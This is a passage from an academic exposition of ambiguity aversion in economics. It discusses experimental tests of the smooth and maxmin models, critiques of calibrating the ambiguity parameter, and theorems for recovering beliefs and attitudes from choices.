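Ninety-seven students at Tilburg University took part. The experimenters classified them by comparing g1, which had a known 1/4 chance of paying, with g2, whose chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. By this measure 31 subjects were ambiguity averse, 50 were neutral and 16 were ambiguity seeking. The next table compares the value of the mixture with the average value of its two components in the 2-ball condition:

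| Attitude to ambiguity | Mixture worth more | Worth the same | Worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (31) | 21 | 3 | 7 |
| Neutral (50) | 13 | 26 | 11 |
| Seeking (16) | 9 | 1 | 6 |

The smooth model predicts "more" for ambiguity-averse subjects, "the same" for neutral ones and "less" for ambiguity-seeking ones. Maxmin and α-maxmin predict "the same" for everybody. Among the 47 subjects who were not neutral, the smooth model predicted 27 correctly and maxmin predicted 4 correctly.

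That comparison makes the smooth model look better than it should, because a small error is enough to break an exact tie. But errors by maxmin bettors should go in both directions about equally, and the ambiguity-averse subjects split 21 to 7. On average, they valued the mixture at €1.06 more than its components in the 2-ball condition and only €0.12 more in the 1-ball condition. This is good evidence that many of them wanted the hedge.

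The results for ambiguity seekers support the smooth model less well. More of them favoured the mixture than disliked it, contrary to the model's prediction. After subtracting each person's result in the 1-ball condition, 10 fit the prediction and 5 go against it, but sixteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The finding for averse subjects also depends somewhat on how subjects are classified. If those who valued g1 and g2 within €0.20 of each other count as neutral, 25 averse subjects remain, and their average premium for the mixture, €0.82, is no longer statistically significant.

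Cubitt and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 86 other students to see whether non-reduction could explain the results. They filled the bag in public with equal numbers of the two kinds of ball, so all the odds were known. Maxmin and the smooth model, as the reply applies it, both predict that g1 and g2 will be equally good. Fifty students valued them equally, but 20 valued g1 more and 16 valued g2 more.

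42% of the students did not reduce a fairly simple compound lottery, compared with 48% who were not neutral in the main experiment. This could support Epstein, but random error would also produce a nearly even split like 20 to 16. Random error is a less likely explanation for the 31 to 16 split in the main experiment. The 20 students who preferred g1 showed some preference for the mixture in the 2-ball condition, but no significant extra preference after accounting for the 1-ball condition. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that this favours the original smooth model over Seo's version. They also warn that they ran the two studies at different times and did not assign students to them at random, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of 20.

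### Other tests of the two models

Yang and Yao (2017), in *Testing ambiguity theories with a mean-preserving design*, report mixed results from earlier work. In a portfolio experiment, David Ahn and colleagues found that models with kinks, a class that includes maxmin, explained most subjects' choices better than smooth ones did. Anna Conte and John Hey found that the smooth model fitted best among the two-stage models they compared. But their subjects faced two-stage lotteries with known odds, and Cubitt and colleagues point out that someone who follows the original smooth model may treat such lotteries as expected utility theory prescribes.

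Yang and Yao's own experiment is a problem for both the maxmin and smooth models. Their subjects drew two balls from an urn of red and white balls, putting the first one back, and earned 50 yuan if the first was red and another 50 if the second was white. Every mix of colours gives an average of 50 yuan, but an even mix is the riskiest, with a 1/4 chance of earning nothing and a 1/4 chance of earning 100. Under either model, someone who dislikes risk should never strictly prefer an urn with a known even mix to one with an unknown mix, because no possible mix is worse than an even one.

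Even so, 46% of the 65 risk-averse subjects chose the known urn when any mix was possible. When Yang and Yao ruled out nearly even mixes, 27% of the 22 risk-averse subjects still did. These subjects appear to have paid to avoid a bet with missing information, even though the missing information could not hurt them, and no choice of φ can explain that.

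## Recovering perceived ambiguity from choices

Choices among bets on colours can leave both μ and φ undetermined. Suppose two people bet on Ellsberg's three-ball urn. The first thinks zero, one and two blue balls are equally likely, and so perceives ambiguity, but has a linear φ and doesn't mind it. The second has a sharply concave φ and would mind ambiguity, but perceives none because they know the urn holds one ball of each colour. Their φ therefore doesn't affect their choices. Both people treat each colour as having a chance of 1/3, so they make the same choices among all bets on the next ball.

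As Epstein notes, if φ is a straight line, any two beliefs with the same mean produce the same choices among ordinary acts. Even with a curved φ, different beliefs can produce the same choices. If φ(x) = 2x − x² and utilities run from 0 to 1, only the average and variance of the possible chances matter. A bettor who thinks zero, one and two blue balls equally likely then ranks all bets on colour exactly like someone who gives equal weight to a 0.06 and a 0.61 chance of blue.

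Second-order acts would tell these people apart, but the meaning of μ and φ then depends on the axiom that Epstein's first experiment attacks.

### Carrying φ from an urn to the stock market

The calibration dispute began with the equity premium puzzle. Shares have returned so much more than safe bonds that standard models can explain the gap only by assuming that people are extremely averse to risk. Epstein quotes Robert Lucas's objection that nobody has found risk aversion parameters of 50 or 100 in the way people diversify portfolios or choose insurance deductibles. A model therefore has to match the data with parameters that are believable on other grounds, and economists can judge whether a parameter is believable only if they know what it means.

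Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji wrote in 2009 that Ellsberg-style experiments could supply a plausible range for the ambiguity aversion parameter in an asset-pricing example. Epstein sees "no justification for such an exercise", because his two-scenario argument is meant to show that φ need not stay the same when the setting changes.

A calculation shows how much depends on μ. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, and someone values a bet on red as highly as a known 0.4 chance of winning. An economist fits the finance papers' function φ(t) = t^(1−α)/(1−α), which becomes the logarithm at α = 1, to this valuation. The economist then predicts the value of a bet on red from a second urn, whose share of red is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

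| Assumed belief about the first urn's share of red | α that fits | Predicted value of the second bet, as a known chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Any share from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The same choice is consistent with mild or strong ambiguity aversion, depending on the belief the economist assumes. Calibration therefore requires a way to recover μ and φ separately in the first setting and a reason to think that φ stays the same in the second. Later theorems have made much more progress on recovering μ and φ than on showing that φ is stable.

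### Repeated draws

*Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures*, a 2014 paper by Klibanoff and colleagues, also examines how to recover perceived ambiguity from choices. It does not cite Epstein's critique, so it is work on the same question rather than a reply.

They suppose that someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, forever. A state is the whole sequence of colours. If a third of the balls are blue, a third of the draws will be blue in the long run. A bet on the long-run share of blue depends only on observed draws, so it is an ordinary act, but its payoff depends on which distribution is true.

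A second draw is enough to distinguish the two bettors described at the start of this section. The bettor who knows the urn's contents gives two blue draws in a row a chance of 1/9, or 0.111. The unsure bettor averages 0, 1/9 and 4/9 to get 0.185. An infinite sequence of draws reveals all of μ, even if φ is linear.

The main axiom, Event Symmetry, makes the draws interchangeable. A bet on "blue, then red" must be as good as a bet on "red, then blue", and the two must remain equally good when the person mixes each with the same third act, in any proportions. The two unrelated urns in Epstein's second experiment violate the mixing requirement, since f1 and f2 are equally good but their mixtures g1 and g2 are not. Two draws from a single urn satisfy it, because the mixed bets then have the same chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

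The other, more familiar axioms require a complete and transitive ranking, expected utility for known odds, a preference for acts that do better in every state, and some continuity. Together, the axioms imply that a person evaluates an act by its expected utility under each distribution in some set, and that under each of these distributions the draws are independent with unchanging odds. The axioms don't specify how the person combines those expected utilities, so versions of both maxmin and the smooth model satisfy them.

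### Relevant measures

More than one set of distributions can represent the same choices, since a modeller can always add distributions that the person ignores. To find the relevant ones, Klibanoff and colleagues look for pairs of acts that give the same lottery over prizes under every distribution outside a small neighbourhood of a given distribution. That distribution is a relevant measure if, for every such neighbourhood, however small, the person strictly prefers one act to the other in some pair. The neighbourhoods are unnecessary when there are only a few candidate distributions. For example, a blue share of 2/3 is then relevant if the person cares what an act pays if the long-run share is 2/3.

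Theorem 3.2 makes this connection exact. If a measure is not relevant, the person does not care what acts pay when the long-run frequencies lie close to it. By Theorem 3.3, the relevant measures are enough to represent the person's choices, and any other set that represents those choices must contain the relevant measures, up to limit points. It is therefore reasonable to read the relevant measures as the distributions that the person considers possible.

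Theorem 3.4 shows that two people can be ranked by ambiguity aversion only if they have the same relevant measures. A is more ambiguity averse than B if B accepts every act that A accepts in place of a known lottery, and likewise for strict preferences. Suppose that B considers a blue share of 2/3 possible and A does not. Each chooses between $100 for certain and an act that pays $50 if the long-run share is 2/3 and $100 otherwise. A is indifferent, while B strictly prefers the certain $100. A therefore accepts an act that B rejects, so A is not more ambiguity averse than B. If A considers the share possible and B does not, replacing the $50 penalty with a bonus leads to a similar contradiction.

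The argument assumes that people always want a better prize in an event they consider possible, whatever the act yields in other events. The smooth model satisfies this because φ is strictly increasing. Maxmin can violate it, because a better prize under one distribution does not raise an act's value if another distribution remains the worst case. Adding a distribution to a maxmin bettor's set can also make the bettor more ambiguity averse and change the relevant measures at the same time. Critics have long objected that the maxmin set mixes belief with attitude in this way, and the smooth model has an advantage here.

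In the smooth model with repeated draws, the relevant measures are exactly the distributions to which μ gives weight (Theorem 4.3). Suppose two people, A and B, have the same u, smooth enough φs and more than one distribution in mind. Then A is more ambiguity averse than B exactly when A's φ is more concave *and* their μs are identical (Theorem 4.4). The corresponding theorem in the 2005 article had to assume identical beliefs.

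This is because φ is nearly straight over a small range, so people value very small bets by their average chance of winning. A cannot value a small bet on an event, or a small bet against it, more than B does. Since each person's chances of winning the two bets add up to one, A and B must agree on both. They therefore hold the same beliefs about events such as "the long-run share of blue is 1/3".

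### A rival set that grows with ambiguity aversion

In 2004, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed another way to extract a set of distributions from choices. They keep only the preferences between two acts that still hold when both acts are mixed with any third act. One act is then "unambiguously" better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the extracted set. Their method doesn't require repeated draws or symmetry.

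Klibanoff and colleagues show that the rival set can depend on ambiguity attitude. In their example, a person considers two distributions equally likely, utilities run from −1 to 1, and φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more ambiguity aversion. Each member of the rival set is a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights that depend on the slope of φ at the person's expected utility under each one. If that expected utility is 1 under the first distribution and −1 under the second, a small improvement under the second counts e^(2θ) times as much as the same improvement under the first. Swapping the two expected utilities also swaps the weights.

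| θ | Value of extra utility at −1 relative to 1 | Possible weights on the first distribution | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line φ | 1 | 0.50 only | both |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.27 to 0.73 | both |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.12 to 0.88 | both |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.02 to 0.98 | both |

The person's belief is the same in every row, but the rival set widens as θ rises. An economist who took that set to represent perceived ambiguity would conclude that the person knew less in the last row than in the others. Ghirardato and Marciano Siniscalchi describe the members of the set as candidate solutions to optimisation problems, and such solutions depend on attitudes as well as beliefs.

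### One person in two settings

Theorem 3.4 implies that a pure change in ambiguity aversion does not change the relevant measures. Calibration requires that φ stay the same when a person's information changes, which the theorem does not establish. If news rules out some compositions of an urn, the relevant measures change, and the theorem implies only that we cannot rank the person's old and new preferences by ambiguity aversion, which can be true whether or not φ changes.

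Klibanoff and colleagues suggest constraining perceived ambiguity rather than φ. For example, an economist could require the relevant measures to include the distribution observed in past data. This would tie perceived ambiguity to evidence, but it would not determine how concave an investor's φ should be.

Symmetry also limits the application to markets, where a return in a recession isn't interchangeable with one in a boom. A more realistic extension of the theory still requires investors to regard observations as interchangeable, but only those with the same description. A relevant measure is then a rule that assigns a distribution to each description, like a regression model with particular coefficients.

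The axiom Epstein disputed also has a counterpart in the smooth model with repeated draws, where people rank bets on long-run frequencies by expected utility, just as they rank second-order acts in the 2005 article. Someone who made Ellsberg's choices when betting on long-run frequencies would contradict the model. Nobody can settle such bets exactly, because that would take infinitely many draws.

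### Finding the hypotheses in the choices

In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Denti and Pomatto require that the set of distributions be identifiable, meaning that the full description of the state reveals with certainty which distribution was true. They need neither infinite draws nor second-order acts. Long-run frequencies identify the distribution in the repeated-draw setting, and so does a state that records both the colour of the ball and the contents of the urn. The colour alone does not, because a red ball could have come from any of the three compositions.

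They find the distributions through Savage's sure-thing principle. An event satisfies the principle if the principle holds both for acts that differ only inside the event and for acts that differ only outside it. The event "the ball is red or blue" does not satisfy it for anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices, but "the urn holds two blue balls" does for someone who follows the smooth model, because the formula computes a value for each composition separately and then adds these values up.

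Under the main axiom, if one act is at least as good as another conditional on every possible event of this kind, it must remain at least as good after both are mixed with any third act. The idea is that uncertainty about these events is the only source of ambiguity, so hedging gives no reason to reverse a preference that holds whichever of them occurs.

Recovery then uses only ordinary acts. Bets on the sure-thing events obey Savage's axioms, so they reveal the person's beliefs about those events and a utility function for prizes. Comparing that function with u, which comes from choices at known odds, gives φ. Choices conditional on the events reveal the distributions. Denti and Pomatto prove that μ is unique and that φ is unique up to its scale and starting point, unless φ is linear. In that case, every event satisfies the sure-thing principle and choices reveal only the mean of μ.

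Denti and Pomatto accept that, in Epstein's first experiment, ambiguity neutrality towards second-order acts can seem counterintuitive. In their version of the smooth model, people are neutral only towards bets on sure-thing events, and each person's choices determine which events those are. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices over the labels in the construction urn thereby shows that the labels aren't sure-thing events for them. Denti and Pomatto compare this to maxmin, which looks extremely pessimistic if a modeller imposes the set of distributions but less so if the set is derived from the person's choices.

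This is a better answer than assuming that people are neutral about whatever a modeller calls second-order. But it relies on the strong assumption that the person has in mind some set of facts that would resolve the ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto concede that a policy maker facing climate change may have no idea what those facts are. Their theorem also requires a belief that gives no single distribution positive weight, which rules out a literal three-ball urn.

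They describe φ as a trait that is meant to stay the same across decision problems. Uniqueness is necessary for that but not sufficient, because an economist could recover a unique φ from bets on urns and a different one from share purchases. The theorem does provide a way to measure and compare the two.

### Recovery from asset purchases

An economist could also try to recover φ from market choices. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, suppose we observe how much an investor consumes today and how much of each asset they buy at every set of prices. They assume some two-period smooth ambiguity utility produced this behaviour and ask whether any other such utility could have produced it too.

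An economist cannot always infer an investor's attitude to risk or beliefs from the assets the investor buys. In one example, two investors with different attitudes to risk buy the same assets at every price. In another, the economist already knows u and φ but cannot recover μ. The investor has logarithmic utility and can buy only one ambiguous asset, whose average log return is the same under both candidate distributions. Demand for the asset therefore carries no information about which distribution the investor thinks is more likely.

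Recovery works when the right assets exist. An "ambiguity-free" asset is risky, but its payoffs have the same odds under every candidate distribution, like a bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. How an investor divides money between this asset and a safe one depends only on u. For the version based on the original authors' dynamic model, Polemarchakis and colleagues use an asset whose average payoff and average squared payoff are the same under all the distributions except one. Given u and φ, demand for ambiguous assets then reveals μ, if the distributions affect that demand in sufficiently different ways.

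The economist does not need to know in advance which distributions the investor has in mind. In a worked example, the investor gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 to two distributions. If the economist also includes a third that the investor does not have in mind, the method gives it a weight of zero. If the economist keeps the third but omits one of the investor's two, the method returns weights of 0.9 and 0.1. These weights imply purchases that differ from the observed ones, so the economist can detect the error.

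This would avoid carrying φ over from an urn, but it requires data on one investor's purchases at every possible price, which nobody has. The method also assumes the smooth model, and Polemarchakis and colleagues warn that it would mislead if the investor's preferences did not fit that model.

### When people become better off

A φ measured with a €20 prize describes only a narrow range of utilities, while an investor's savings cover a much wider one. It therefore matters whether ambiguity aversion changes as people become better off. Baillon and Placido (2019) tested this in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* with variations on Ellsberg's experiments, and concluded that economists should use models that allow ambiguity aversion to decrease.

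A single fixed φ can produce such a decrease. Suppose a bet's expected utility is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. With φ(x) = √x, the bet is worth 0.45, so ambiguity lowers its value by 0.05. Adding 1 to every utility reduces this loss to 0.015. With the exponential φ of the earlier example at θ = 1, the loss is 0.044 both before and after. The experiment is therefore evidence against the exponential form, but it doesn't show that φ changes. The finance papers' power function allows this kind of decrease, but it keeps aversion constant when all utilities rise in proportion, and Baillon and Placido's data are evidence against that too.

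Another possibility is that people perceive less ambiguity when they are better off. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) lets both μ and φ vary with how good an act is overall, measured by the utility of the sure outcome that the person finds equally good. The model divides the states into at least three groups, one for each distribution, so that no two distributions share a state.

Trades between states in the same group then reveal that group's distribution. If a person is indifferent to a trade that loses a little utility in one state and gains twice as much in another, the first state must be twice as likely under that distribution. Trades between groups reveal the weights in μ and the local shape of φ. Repeating these measurements at different levels of utility tests whether one φ fits them all and whether beliefs stay the same. If both hold, the model reduces to the standard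 smooth model. Baillon and Placido's evidence motivates this exercise, but it does not settle which part of the model changes, and a person's wealth is not the same as the utility level in the model.

Ozbek leaves open the case in which distributions overlap. If several distributions give the same state positive probability, changing the payoff in that state changes several expected utilities at once, and the trades no longer isolate one part of the model. The distributions for Ellsberg's urn overlap when the states are only the three colours, since every composition contains a red ball.
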